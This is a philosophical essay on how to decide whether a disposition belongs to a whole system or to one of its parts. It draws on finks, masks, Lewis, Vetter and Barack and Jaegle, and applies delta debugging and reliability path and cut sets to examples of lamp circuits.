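# How to tell whether a disposition belongs to a whole or to one of its parts

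## Dispositions and the question of what has them

A disposition is a property of being apt to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass breaks when something strikes it, but it is already fragile on the shelf and would be even if nothing ever struck it. Solubility, flammability and a short temper are also dispositions. Everyday loose synonyms for "disposition" include "power", "ability", "capacity" and "tendency". Philosophers call the blow the stimulus, the breaking the manifestation, and the glass, which has the disposition, the bearer.

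With a glass, it is obvious what has the disposition. It is less obvious when several things work together. A battery, a wire and a socket, joined correctly, light any bulb that someone screws in, and none of them does this alone. Two people may be able to lift a piano that neither could lift alone. But if one of them turns out to be strong enough without help, it would be misleading to credit the ability to the pair.

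Deciding whether a disposition belongs to a whole or to one of its parts requires some account of what it is to have a disposition, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to give. Part of the difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that an object never has to do anything in particular to have the dispositions it has. One tumbler may be fragile and another not, even if they have stood side by side for a century and the same things have happened to both.

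### The simple conditional analysis

The natural first attempt is to say that a fragile glass is one that would break if something struck it. Put generally:

*x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.*

This is the simple conditional analysis, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed. It is attractive because it replaces a rather mysterious property with a claim about what would happen in a situation one can often set up. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, remarked that all of us used to believe it. He then called it false and credited C. B. Martin with refuting it. Martin's argument had circulated by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994.

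Martin's example is an electric wire, which is live if it is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. The wire is attached to a device, which Martin named an electro-fink, that detects the touch of a conductor and at once makes the wire dead. The wire is live as long as no conductor touches it. If a conductor did touch it, the wire would go dead and no current would flow. So the untouched wire has the disposition, even though the matching conditional, that it would conduct a current if a conductor touched it, is false.

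The device can also do the reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment a conductor touches it. The conditional is then true, since the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but the wire is dead until that happens. The analysis therefore fails because the truth of the conditional is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the disposition.

In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield (2008) uses "fink" for something that removes the ground of a disposition after the stimulus arrives but before the disposition can show. His example is a person with a bucket, ready to douse a flammable object as soon as a flame comes near. A reverse fink, in this usage, supplies a missing disposition at the moment of the stimulus. The labels vary in the literature, since in Martin's usage a fink makes a dead wire live in its ordinary mode and a live wire dead on its "reverse cycle", and some later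 writers follow him.

A fink can be real even if it takes a moment to act. Lewis pointed out that many manifestations are processes, and that a process can stop half-way. If the response is a current strong enough and long enough to electrocute someone, then a fast circuit-breaker is a real fink, because it can cut the current before that response is complete. This answers the objection that a device that takes time to act lets some current flow first, which makes the conditional true after all, while a device that acts instantly is a fantasy about which we needn't trust our intuitions. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) makes the same point with a nuclear pile that is disposed to melt down if someone pulls out its moderating rods. The meltdown comes only after the chain reaction has built up enough heat, so the pile can lose the disposition in the meantime.

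### Masks and mimics

Finks remove the disposition, but a second family of counterexamples, called masks or antidotes, leaves it in place and interferes with its effect. A fragile glass packed in enough soft material will survive a blow, although the packing has not changed the glass. Similarly, a dose of poison may fail to kill someone who took the antidote beforehand, although the poison in that person's stomach is chemically unchanged.

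Finks and antidotes differ in what they act on. According to Bird, a disposition normally shows when the properties of the object that underlie it work together with certain further conditions, usually in the surroundings. A fink removes the properties, while an antidote disrupts the further conditions. A fink therefore has to act after the stimulus and before the manifestation, whereas packing can be put around a glass years before anyone drops it.

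Mimics are the reverse of masks. Lewis's example, which he owed more or less to Daniel Nolan, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man nearby hates styrofoam, and when he hears the sound he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but we hesitate to call it fragile. Lewis thought this was because the word "fragile" seems to require that the breaking happen through a certain direct and standard process. Other words, such as "lethal", don't require this. Everyone calls HIV a lethal virus, even though it kills mainly indirectly, by disabling the body's defences against other infections.

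A few philosophers still defend the simple analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it has a more complicated disposition, to break when struck *in the absence of packing*, and the corresponding conditional is true.

Bird has a good argument against applying the remedy to every disposition. Suppose we redefine "poisonous" as "disposed to kill when taken in the absence of any antidote to any poison". A patient with dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, in his body is bitten by a cobra and dies. The venom killed him because it was poisonous. We can't say so on the new definition, because an antidote to some poison was present and so the stimulus in the definition never occurred. Defining each kind of poison separately, as Bird allows, solves this problem, but nobody can list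 everything that might interfere with even one poison. In practice, people name the interferences they know about and accept that the list is incomplete.

### Lewis's repair, and where a disposition lies

Lewis kept a conditional in his analysis but added a reference to the object's intrinsic properties. On his account, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s just in case x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r. This handles both finks and reverse finks, because a finked glass would have broken if it had kept B, while a thing with only a reverse fink doesn't have B in the first place.

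The property B is the *causal basis* of the disposition. In a glass, it is some feature of the microstructure. Fragile things need not share a basis. One may be fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and another because of weak bonds between its molecules. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is its basis (Armstrong's view) or the further property of having some suitable basis (the view of Prior, Pargetter and Jackson). Lewis worded his analysis to be neutral between these views. It is also an open question whether every disposition has a separate basis; an electron's charge, for example, may not have one.

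Lewis's full statement contains one more safeguard. Imagine a glass that has half of what it takes to be fragile and would gain the other half at the moment of the blow. The half it already has would be among the causes of the breaking, but it would not be enough of the cause to make the glass fragile now. Lewis therefore required B, together with the stimulus, to be a complete cause so far as the intrinsic properties of x are concerned. Causes outside x may go unlisted. This is sensible, since a poison can't kill without a body to work on, but it means that the formula alone doesn't determine how much outside help a thing may have before we should stop calling the disposition its own.

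A property is intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of its surroundings, as with shape, so that an exact duplicate anywhere else would have it too. Being the tallest vase in the room is extrinsic because it depends on the other vases. Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, which means that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He used this principle to defend Martin. Suppose a sorcerer has resolved to cast a hardening spell on one particular glass the moment anything strikes it. The glass is a duplicate of the others from its production line, which are fragile, so it is fragile too, and the disposition that would save it belongs to the sorcerer.

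Lewis used the same principle to decide which of two people has a disposition. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him will get hurt, because he has a very big brother who is neither. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother, because its causal basis consists of the brother's intrinsic properties. So we find the bearer of a disposition by looking for the thing that contains its causal basis.

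I think this is a good rule of thumb, but it isn't a law, because some dispositions seem to be extrinsic. Shoemaker pointed out that a key can lose its disposition to open his front door if someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. One can reply that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it retains. McKitrick rejects that reply, and adds weight, vulnerability and visibility to the list of extrinsic dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with her and treats Lewis's principle as false.

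Martin's wire is an awkward case for Lewis's principle. As Bird describes it, the wire is live because it is connected to a generator, and the electro-fink makes it dead by cutting that connection. An exact duplicate of the wire lying in a drawer is not live. The encyclopedia suggests the free electrons in the wire as the causal basis, but the duplicate has those too. Anyone who holds Lewis's principle should therefore attribute the disposition to the wire and the generator together, since attributing it to the wire alone would make it extrinsic.

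Lewis's analysis also works less well for masks than for finks. The packed glass keeps its microstructure throughout the blow but doesn't break. Lewis preferred to specify the stimulus so that it excludes the mask, so that a poison is a substance disposed to kill if taken *without its antidote*. Treating the glass the same way suggests that, while packed, it is no longer disposed to break when struck. But its unpacked duplicate certainly is, and by Lewis's own principle duplicates have the same dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this tension, which seems real to me.

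### When a whole has a disposition that no part has

Lewis came close to the question of wholes and parts in passing. In his example, a certain disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow if the two came together. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect Lewis, that Lewis is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the system made up of both is disposed to respond when its parts come together. Lewis thought that it does not matter which we say when nothing interferes. It does matter if meeting the disc would alter Lewis and leave the disc unchanged, because then his disposition and that of the pair are finkish, but the disc's is not.

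He gave no general procedure for finding the system that has a disposition. David Barack (University of Pennsylvania) and Andrew Jaegle (DeepMind) propose one in *Extended Intelligence* (2022), as part of a larger argument about intelligence. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. To support treating intelligence as a disposition, they cite four marks from McKitrick: a disposition has a characteristic manifestation, specific circumstances trigger it, a conditional about what would happen is typically true of its bearer, and people can refer to it as "the disposition to" do something.

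The paper is a preprint, posted in September 2022 on arXiv, which hosts papers without peer review. As of February 2026, its record there shows a single version and no journal reference. No published version or reply seems to have appeared, although a reply in an obscure venue would be easy to miss. Readers therefore have to judge the argument for themselves.

Their question is when a whole acquires a disposition that its parts do not possess. They answer with three conditions:

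1. None of the system's proper subsystems has the disposition. (A proper subsystem is some but not all of the parts, in the arrangement they have in the system.)
2. The system as a whole has it.
3. Some change to the system would stop the disposition from showing, but the system as it stands does show it under some conditions.

The first two conditions together pick out a *minimal bearer*, a system that has the disposition while nothing smaller inside it does. The second condition alone would admit far too many systems. If someone tapes a pebble to the battery of the lamp circuit, the battery, wire, socket and pebble together will still light a bulb. That system fails the first condition because the circuit without the pebble is a proper subsystem and lights bulbs just as well. The pair made up of the strong piano-lifter and his superfluous friend fails for the same reason.

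The first half of the third condition requires that a fink be possible. For the lamp circuit, a short circuit would be a fink, because it would keep the circuit from lighting anything. The second half excludes any system that supposedly has a disposition but, as it is, prevents that disposition from ever showing. Barack and Jaegle call such a system an autofink and argue that none can exist. On their view, an apparent autofink is a sign that we have picked the wrong system or credited it with a disposition it lacks. Other philosophers think an object can contain its own fink, and if they are right, the third condition needs amending.

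To get this condition, Barack and Jaegle need some link between dispositions and conditionals. They drop the "if and only if" of the simple analysis and keep one direction: if a system has a disposition, then some sentence of the form "if the system underwent this stimulus, it would respond in this way" is true. Martin's finked live wire looks like a counterexample to that direction too, and they respond with an argument about how such sentences should be read.

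They also reject Lewis's repair, in my view too quickly. The version they discuss requires the system to keep a property B for long enough, but it omits Lewis's requirements that B be intrinsic and that B help cause the response. They object that anyone who tries to say in general terms what B is will end up naming the very disposition under analysis. But Lewis needs only that the object has some intrinsic property that would help cause the response, and he can leave open which property that is. A materials scientist can look for it in a glass without using the word "fragile".

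The first two conditions apply whichever side of this disagreement is right. One can still ask Lewis's question about each subsystem, namely whether it contains a causal basis for the response or only part of one. The battery in the lamp circuit, for example, contains only part of one.

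## Stating the disposition and listing what might have it

The battery in the lamp circuit is disposed to drive a current through any wire attached to it. Barack and Jaegle stress that this is not yet a disposition to light bulbs, because a current lights nothing without a socket to carry it into a bulb. If the question were only what can drive a current through a wire, the answer would be the battery alone, and the socket would be as superfluous as the pebble taped to the battery.

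Before people take a system apart, they need to say which disposition they are asking about. This means specifying the stimulus, the response, how good the response has to be, and the list of parts. When people leave some of these unstated, they can disagree about what has a disposition while talking about two different ones.

### What to fix first

For the lamp circuit, the stimulus is someone screwing a bulb into the socket, and the response is the bulb lighting. The stimulus doesn't include everything the bulb needs to light. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick 1999) uses "circumstances of manifestation" for a disposition's trigger together with the necessary background conditions, such as a suitable temperature. The speaker has some choice about which conditions count as the trigger and which as background.

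Changing only the threshold for success can change whether a disposition belongs to each part or only to the whole. Suppose two pumps are draining a flooded cellar. Either alone would empty it in two days, and together they would do it in one. Each pump has the disposition to empty the cellar within a week, but only the pair has the disposition to empty it within a day.

Barack and Jaegle want intelligence to cover everything from dismal performance to the best possible, so they set a low threshold for it. A rock has no disposition to play tennis, even if many balls are served to it, but someone who makes misshapen, barely edible pancakes does have the disposition to make pancakes.

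This seems reasonable, but it makes their conclusion harder to reach. They argue that an agent's performance generally changes with its context, so the disposition belongs to the agent and context together. With a low threshold, a drop in performance isn't enough to show this. A good cook in a strange kitchen may make worse pancakes and still have the disposition to make pancakes. To show that the cook alone lacks it, one would have to find that the performance falls below the minimum.

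Letting dispositions come in degrees also avoids a single cut-off. *Potentiality and Possibility* (Vetter 2010) treats dispositions as one kind of potentiality, Vetter's general term for what a thing can do or undergo. A glass has a potentiality to break, and we call it fragile if the degree is high enough. The glass and its styrofoam packing together also have a potentiality for the glass to break, but to a much lower degree. A whole can also have a potentiality to a higher degree than its part does. For example, a person has the potentiality for long hair to a higher degree than the hair does by itself, because hair stops growing once it is cut off.

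If that is right, "no part has the disposition" will often mean that no part has enough of it, and someone has to set the threshold. The threshold can vary with the kind of thing being described. McKitrick notes that movers may call an old house very fragile, meaning fragile for a house, even though it would probably survive blows that shatter crystal. She advises fixing the comparison class before asking whether the thing could lose the property through a change in its surroundings. People who test AI systems face a similar choice when they set a pass rate.

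Barack and Jaegle list three parts, so there are six proper subsystems to check, the three single parts and the three pairs. In general, *n* parts give 2ⁿ − 2 proper subsystems, leaving out the whole and the empty collection. Ten parts give 1,022.

Whether the circuit is a minimal bearer also depends on how finely one divides the system. If the wire is a single item on the list, the circuit needs it. But if each centimetre of wire is listed separately, some of the slack is probably unnecessary, so the circuit as it stands is not a minimal bearer.

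The list also has to fit the stimulus. The bulb isn't on the list because the disposition is to light whatever bulb someone screws in. If we counted a bulb already in its socket as a fourth part, we would need a different stimulus, such as closing a switch.

### Three descriptions of a key and a lock

People can agree about all the physics and still disagree about what has a disposition. Take a key and the front door it opens. We can say that the key has a disposition to open the door, that the key and the door have one jointly, or that a larger object made up of both has one.

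We ordinarily say that the key has the disposition to open the front door, as when someone holding a bunch of keys asks which one opens it. The disposition is then extrinsic, because the key loses it when a locksmith changes the lock. This example is Shoemaker's, and McKitrick's 2003 paper on extrinsic dispositions builds on it.

She argues in the same way about vulnerability and weight. A city is vulnerable to air attack until someone builds a defence system outside its boundary that shoots down every hostile plane. The city itself hasn't changed, but it is no longer vulnerable. If a thing's weight is its disposition to press down on a scale, the thing loses some weight on the way to the Moon.

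A disposition is extrinsic if a thing can gain or lose it through changes elsewhere. Needing outside help to show the disposition isn't enough to make it extrinsic. For example, a sleeping pill is disposed to put people to sleep when they swallow it. We have to mention swallowers and sleep to state this disposition, and the pill needs a swallower to show it, but the pill has the disposition even in a sealed bottle. McKitrick calls such a disposition relationally specified, and it may still be intrinsic.

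In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) denies that any dispositions are extrinsic. On his definition, an object has a disposition if and only if it would interact with another object in a certain manner under a certain condition. The key therefore keeps its disposition to open the door after the locksmith changes the lock, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. Park adds that the key has this disposition simply because of its shape and solidity, which don't depend on the door. He also accuses McKitrick of inconsistency. She accepts that a brittle glass may never break, so he thinks she should accept that the key may keep a disposition it can't currently show.

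I don't think there is any inconsistency. The glass on the shelf hasn't broken because nothing has struck it. Someone has put the key in the new lock and tried to turn it, so the key has had its stimulus, but the door has stayed shut. Park avoids this problem by adding a change of lock to the condition, but then too many keys qualify, because any key would open the door if someone first fitted a matching lock.

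Park's treatment of the city has a similar problem. He says the defended city is still vulnerable, partly because it *would be* vulnerable if someone destroyed the defences. But this is what one would expect of a city that isn't vulnerable now.

Park's appeal to Ockham's razor is more persuasive. The shapes of the key and the lock, together with the turning, explain why the door opens. A further property of the key, which it can gain or lose when a locksmith changes the lock, doesn't seem to explain anything more. Park also says that extrinsic dispositions are causally inert on McKitrick's own account, but the passage he quotes only rules out one explanation of how they could be causes. In her thesis, McKitrick says that their causal role needs some explanation.

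Park's remaining argument is that an object would have dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. This is plausible for the fragility of a glass, but much less plausible for a disposition to open *this* door, because the door wouldn't exist in that world.

Vetter offers a way to keep most of what both sides want. She begins with a strategy from George Molnar, who also held that dispositions are intrinsic. The key has an intrinsic power to open locks of a certain shape, and the door has an intrinsic power to be opened by keys of a certain shape. Molnar held that these facts make it true that the key can open this door, without any further power.

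Vetter agrees about the facts but adds that the two intrinsic potentialities combine into a *joint potentiality*, which the key and the door have together. It is intrinsic to the pair because it depends on nothing outside them. Because the key shares in it, the key also has an extrinsic potentiality to open the door, much as sitting on a chair gives a person the property of sitting on something. She thinks her remaining disagreement with Molnar is about parsimony, and she doesn't try to settle it. Her 2015 book *Potentiality* keeps this account of the key, and Koslicki summarises it in *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*.

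Lewis's disc and observer are a similar case, since each is disposed to respond to the other. But Lewis was willing to speak of a two-part system, while Vetter attributes a joint potentiality to several things and not to one thing they make up, so she need not assume that any two objects, however scattered, compose a third. The people in a crowd can be jointly disposed to stampede whether or not the crowd is an object in its own right.

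A drawback of this approach is that joint potentialities are everywhere. Vetter says that all the trees on earth jointly have a potentiality to blossom at the same time. *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality* (Pickup 2016), a reading-group handout on her book, says that she sets no necessary condition for having a joint potentiality beyond the trivial one of existing. A battery in Oslo and a socket in Lima therefore have joint potentialities, although they light nothing where they are. To explain why the lamp circuit lights bulbs and these two don't, we need to mention how the parts are arranged, as Barack and Jaegle do.

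The remaining description attributes the disposition to a single object made up of the key and the door. This preserves Lewis's principle that dispositions are intrinsic, because any exact duplicate of the key-and-door system would open in the same way. McKitrick accepts that a joint disposition can be intrinsic in this sense. This description also fits most naturally with questions about systems. But a key in someone's pocket and a door across town make a rather odd object. Vetter conjectures that if the two do compose something, it has the same potentialities that they have jointly. So when we compare a whole with its parts, it probably doesn't matter whether we speak of the pair or the composite.

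Whether we count extrinsic dispositions matters more. Pickup reports Vetter's view that things with a joint potentiality always also have extrinsic potentialities. If the battery, wire and socket jointly have a potentiality to light bulbs, the battery in the circuit has an extrinsic potentiality to be such that a bulb lights. If this counted as having the disposition, no system could satisfy Barack and Jaegle's first condition, that none of its proper subsystems has the disposition.

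The condition should therefore be about the dispositions that a part would still have without the other parts. If a battery is put in a drawer, a bulb screwed into the socket would no longer light, but the battery would still be disposed to drive a current. Barack and Jaegle seem to mean this, since they consider "the battery alone".

### Adding the missing parts to the stimulus

The most serious threat to the claim that no part of the circuit lights bulbs does not depend on extrinsic dispositions. Consider this sentence:

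*The battery is disposed to light a bulb if someone connects it to a wire and a socket and screws the bulb in.*

A battery in a drawer would light a bulb if it were suitably connected to one. The same is true of every duplicate of that battery, so the disposition looks intrinsic. If it counts as a disposition to light bulbs, then the whole circuit isn't a minimal bearer, because a proper subsystem, the battery, also has the disposition. The same reasoning applies to the two people lifting the piano, since each is disposed to lift it if someone strong enough takes the other end.

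Lewis's analysis doesn't help here, because in *Finkish Dispositions* he allowed the list of causes to omit those outside the thing. If the causal basis is the battery's charge, and the stimulus includes the wire, the socket and connecting them, then the battery has every intrinsic property it needs. If the stimulus is just that someone screws in a bulb, the battery contains only part of a causal basis, but the larger stimulus supplies the rest. Lewis's analysis does exclude the pebble. If someone taped the pebble to a complete circuit and screwed in a bulb, the bulb would light, but no property of the pebble would help to cause this.

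One can reply that the sentence describes a different disposition because it has a different stimulus. This is correct, but we then need a reason to prefer the smaller stimulus. A poison acts on a body, which is far more complicated than a wire and a socket, yet we still say that the poison has the disposition to kill.

Another reply is that the battery has only what Shoemaker calls a *conditional power* to light bulbs. A thing has a power conditionally on some further properties if it has a property that would be enough for the power when combined with them, and they would not be enough without it. Being knife-shaped, for instance, gives a thing the power to cut wood on condition that it is also the right size and made of steel. A knife made of butter has the right shape and would cut wood if it turned to steel, but it would be absurd to say that it can cut wood. Perhaps it is just as wrong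 to say that the battery can light bulbs.

The two cases differ, however. Turning the butter into steel replaces the knife's material, and the cutting then depends on a hardness that the butter never had. Connecting the battery leaves it almost unchanged, and the charge that lights the bulb was already there when the battery was in the drawer. The battery only needs new relations to other things. A glass also needs one, such as being hit by a hammer, before it breaks, and nobody says that its power to break is merely conditional.

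The comparison with the butter knife does not show that the battery lacks the disposition, on either reading of "merely conditional". If a power is merely conditional whenever it needs something outside its bearer, then fragility and toxicity are merely conditional too. If a power is merely conditional only when its bearer must first change internally, then the knife's power is merely conditional but the battery's is not.

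Vetter's notion of an *iterated potentiality*, a potentiality to acquire a potentiality, is more useful. Someone who can't play the violin but could learn has an iterated potentiality to play it, and a desk doesn't. Koslicki gives the example of liquid water, which can't break but can freeze into ice, which can break. The battery in the drawer is somewhat similar. Someone can wire it into a circuit, which gives it the extrinsic potentiality to light bulbs, and someone can then use the circuit by screwing in a bulb. The sentence about the battery presents these two steps as a single stimulus.

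This suggests a rule that the stimulus may include things that happen to the system but may not supply parts that are on the list. If we say the battery has the disposition to light bulbs because it would light one given a wire and a socket, we must say the same of the wire given a battery and a socket, and of the socket given a battery and a wire. All three would then have the disposition, and we could no longer distinguish a part that can light a bulb from a part that only helps.

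It also doesn't work to use one large stimulus for every candidate. Suppose the stimulus is someone bringing a charged battery, a wire and a socket, connecting them, and screwing in a bulb. The bulb will light whichever candidate we began with, and even if we began with an empty table. The objection therefore needs a different stimulus for each candidate, consisting of whatever that candidate lacks. But then we are testing each candidate for a different disposition, so even if they all pass, we learn nothing about the disposition we started with.

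The rule is still only as reliable as the list of parts. In a workshop full of loose wire and sockets, an electrician may say that one battery will light your bulb and that the dead battery on the bench won't. This is sensible because only the batteries are in question. So the claim that no part has the disposition depends on a stimulus and a list of parts. Once we have fixed these, the physical facts determine whether the claim is true.

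Most of the dispute about intelligence is over what belongs on the list of things that might have the disposition, which matters little for the lamp circuit. When Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence has the usual marks of a disposition, they define its stimulus very broadly. An intelligent agent performs a task successfully when it is motivated to do so, "under conditions where the tasks can be performed successfully". They present this as a preliminary wording that does not yet separate the agent from its context. But a critic could accept the wording and still say that intelligence is a disposition of the agent, which shows when the context is suitable. To answer this, they need a reason to count the context as part of the system. The lamp example can't provide one, because it starts with the wire and the socket already on the list.

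### How the dispositions of parts contribute

Even if the battery isn't disposed to light bulbs, its disposition to drive a current is a large part of why the circuit is disposed to light them. Vetter compares the potentialities of a whole to a resultant force and those of its parts to the component forces. Some add to each other, and others detract. For example, a glass and the styrofoam it is packed in together have the potentiality for the glass to break, but to a lower degree because the styrofoam has the potentiality to absorb a blow. Vetter says she can't explain exactly how the components combine.

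Applied ontologists, who write formal vocabularies so that different databases can share information, need to record such contributions. One approach is to allow dispositions to have other dispositions as parts, just as objects can have other objects as parts. A border crossing, for example, is disposed to let some people through and keep others out. Its fence is disposed to stop people from walking round, its gate to open and close, and its guards to check papers. Each of these dispositions can be part of the crossing's disposition to control who passes, though none is itself a disposition to control who passes. In the same way, the battery's disposition to drive a current can be part of the circuit's disposition to light bulbs.

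The two pumps in the cellar are different, because each pump has the same kind of disposition as the pair and is only slower. Not every disposition of a part is part of the whole's disposition. A guard who is part of the whole may be disposed to sneeze in spring, but this has nothing to do with controlling the crossing.

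## Removing parts to find the smallest system that has the disposition

After fixing the stimulus and listing the parts, people can find out which parts a disposition depends on by removing some and checking whether the rest still has it. Barack and Jaegle do this for the lamp circuit as a thought experiment. They discuss the battery, the wire and the socket one by one, and say that similar reasoning covers the pairs. The table sets out all six proper subsystems. "Wire" means both the lead from the battery to the socket and the lead back.

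| What remains | What it is disposed to do | Why no bulb lights |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Drive a current through any wire attached to it | Nothing carries the current away, and there is nowhere to screw in a bulb |
| Wire | Conduct a current from a source to whatever takes it up | There is no source and nowhere to screw in a bulb |
| Socket | Pass current from a live wire to a bulb | No current reaches it |
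| Battery and wire | Send a current through anything that joins the ends of the wire | There is nowhere to screw in a bulb |
| Battery and socket | Drive a current, and hold a bulb | A gap separates the battery from the socket |
| Wire and socket | Carry current to a bulb from any source someone attaches | There is no source |

Some of these verdicts depend on easily overlooked details of the stimulus and the arrangement of the parts. A battery and a wire can light a bulb without a socket if someone holds the ends of the wire against the bulb's contacts, but that is a different stimulus from screwing a bulb into the socket. The battery and the socket might also light a bulb without the wire if someone pressed their contacts together, but then they would no longer be arranged as they are in the lamp.

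The battery alone, the wire alone, and the two together have no socket, so nobody can give them the stimulus. Barack and Jaegle count them as failing, which fits the rule that the stimulus may not supply listed parts.

### The test stated formally

Call the whole collection of parts N, and let n be the number of parts in it. For any subset S of N, let f(S) be 1 if the parts in S, arranged as they are in the whole, have the disposition, and 0 if they don't. The whole is a minimal bearer when

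*f(N) = 1, and f(S) = 0 for every non-empty proper subset S of N.*

The empty subset is a useful control, even though it leaves no system to test. If the bulb contained a small battery, it would light with no lamp there, and we would learn nothing by removing parts of the lamp. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), which explains a method for finding minimal sets, excludes such cases by requiring that the property fail for the empty set.

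Testing every proper subsystem becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. A system of 20 parts has 2²⁰ − 2 = 1,048,574 proper subsystems, and testing one a minute, day and night, would take almost two years.

A much shorter test is enough if the disposition is *monotone*, meaning that adding parts never destroys it. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) defines a monotone property as one that, whenever it holds for a set, also holds for every larger set that contains it. For example, a list of statements that contradicts itself still does so when you add another statement.

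Suppose f is monotone and the whole lights bulbs, but removing any single part stops it from doing so. Any proper subsystem S lacks at least one part, p, so it lies inside the system made up of everything except p. If S lit bulbs, that system would too, because f is monotone. It doesn't, so neither does S. To show that no proper subsystem lights bulbs, we therefore only need to test the whole and then the whole with each part removed on its own, which takes 21 tests for 20 parts. In the lamp, once we know the three pairs fail, we know the single parts fail too.

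The argument fails if adding a part can destroy the disposition. If someone lays a metal strip across the battery's terminals, most of the current flows through the strip and the bulb stays dark. So f is 1 for the lamp and 0 for the lamp with the strip.

A short circuit can also make one-at-a-time removal give the wrong answer. Suppose someone adds two metal strips on springs to the lamp, so that each would snap across the terminals if the other weren't holding it back. The lamp now has five parts and still lights bulbs. It stops working if someone removes the battery, the wire or the socket. It also stops if someone removes either strip, because the other then causes a short circuit. Anyone who removed only one part at a time would conclude that all five are necessary, but the lamp works with both strips removed. Holding the remaining strip back by hand wouldn't show that the missing strip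 is unnecessary, because the hand would be replacing it.

Marques-Silva and Janota give the mathematical example of a set having an odd number of members, a property that isn't monotone. Removing one member from a set of three takes the property away, and removing a second restores it.

Programmers run into the same problem when they cut down a file that crashes a program. Deleting one bracket of a matching pair usually makes code invalid, but deleting both may leave it valid. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller therefore distinguishes a *minimal* input, no proper subset of which causes the crash, from a *1-minimal* input, which no longer causes the crash if any single element is deleted. Every minimal input is 1-minimal, but the lamp with two sprung strips shows that the converse is false.

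Zeller's method, delta debugging, aims only for 1-minimality. It splits the input into chunks, tests each chunk alone and the input without that chunk, keeps any smaller input that still causes the crash, and tries again with smaller chunks. The worst case is n² + 3n tests for n elements, or 460 tests for 20 elements. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) published the method in its final form in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*.

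### Path sets, cut sets and a lamp with two batteries

Reliability engineers have a closely related problem, since they need to know which components a machine can lose and still work. Rausand, in *Structure Analysis*, gives each component i a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the component is functioning and 0 if it has failed. A *structure function* φ then gives 1 if the whole system is functioning and 0 if it isn't. The ordinary lamp needs all its parts, so its structure function is the product of their variables:

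*φ = x(battery) · x(wire) · x(socket).*

A *path set* is a set of components that keeps the system working as long as they all work. It is minimal if removing any component would leave a set that is no longer a path set. A *cut set* is a set of components whose joint failure stops the system, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would also stop the system by failing. The ordinary lamp has one minimal path set, the whole lamp, and three minimal cut sets, each containing a single part.

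If f is monotone and we treat removing a part as making it fail, minimal path sets are the same as minimal bearers. Treating removal as failure is usually harmless, but a failed part that stays in place can do damage that a missing part can't. For instance, a battery with an internal short circuit may stop a lamp that would work if someone took that battery out.

Now add a second battery to the lamp, in parallel with the first, so that either can light the bulb without the other. Call the batteries A and B. The lamp works if the wire and the socket work and at least one battery does:

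*φ = x(wire) · x(socket) · [x(A) + x(B) − x(A)·x(B)].*

The bracket is 1 if either battery works and 0 if neither does. The last term prevents it from reaching 2 when both work.

This lamp has four parts (battery A, battery B, a wire and a socket) and 14 non-empty proper subsystems. Two of these subsystems can light a bulb, battery A with the wire and socket, and battery B with the wire and socket. Both are minimal bearers of the disposition, because neither can lose a part and still light a bulb. The four-part lamp isn't a minimal bearer, because it still works without one of its batteries. The minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of parts whose removal stops the lamp from working, are the wire, the socket, and the pair of batteries.

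The lamp can lose battery A or battery B, but not both. Someone who takes out A, sees the bulb light, puts A back, and then does the same with B may conclude that the lamp doesn't need batteries. To find a minimal bearer, one should leave out each part the lamp works without before testing the next. If A is removed first, the lamp still works, so A stays out. Removing B, the wire or the socket then stops the lamp, so each of these goes back in. The result is the lamp with only battery B. Starting with B instead gives the lamp with only battery A.

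For a monotone property, this procedure always ends at a minimal bearer after trying each part once, because a part that was necessary when more of the others were present is still necessary when fewer are. But the order of removal can affect which minimal bearer it finds, and a single run won't reveal any others.

One of Zeller's cases resembles the two batteries. A C program crashed the GNU C compiler, which translates C code into code a computer can run. The compiler had 31 settings that influence how it optimises code, and switching on all of them prevented the crash. After seven tests, Zeller's tool found one setting that prevented the crash alone. Zeller removed that setting from the list, ran the search again, and found another that also prevented it alone. The remaining 29 settings together did not prevent it. The full group of settings was thus disposed to prevent the crash and contained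 two minimal bearers of one part each, but the first search found only one of them.

### Fewest parts or no removable part

Barack and Jaegle use "minimal" in two ways. When they discuss the lamp, they mean that removing any part stops the disposition from showing. Later they describe the minimal system as "the one with the fewest parts". Both definitions pick out the same system for the ordinary lamp, but they can pick out different systems when there is more than one way to light a bulb.

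Suppose a lamp has a bulb that needs 3 volts, powered by a 3-volt battery in parallel with two 1.5-volt cells in series. The battery, wire and socket can light the bulb without the cells, but all three parts are needed. The two cells, wire and socket can also light it without the battery, and all four parts are needed, since removing a cell breaks the series. Both systems are minimal in the sense that no part can be removed, but only the one with the battery has the fewest parts.

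A system with the fewest parts never has a removable part, because removing it would leave a smaller system with the disposition. But a system with no removable part doesn't always have the fewest parts, as the four-part system with the weak cells shows. Such cases are common in engineering. Rausand describes a "bridge" of five components with four minimal path sets, two with two components and two with three.

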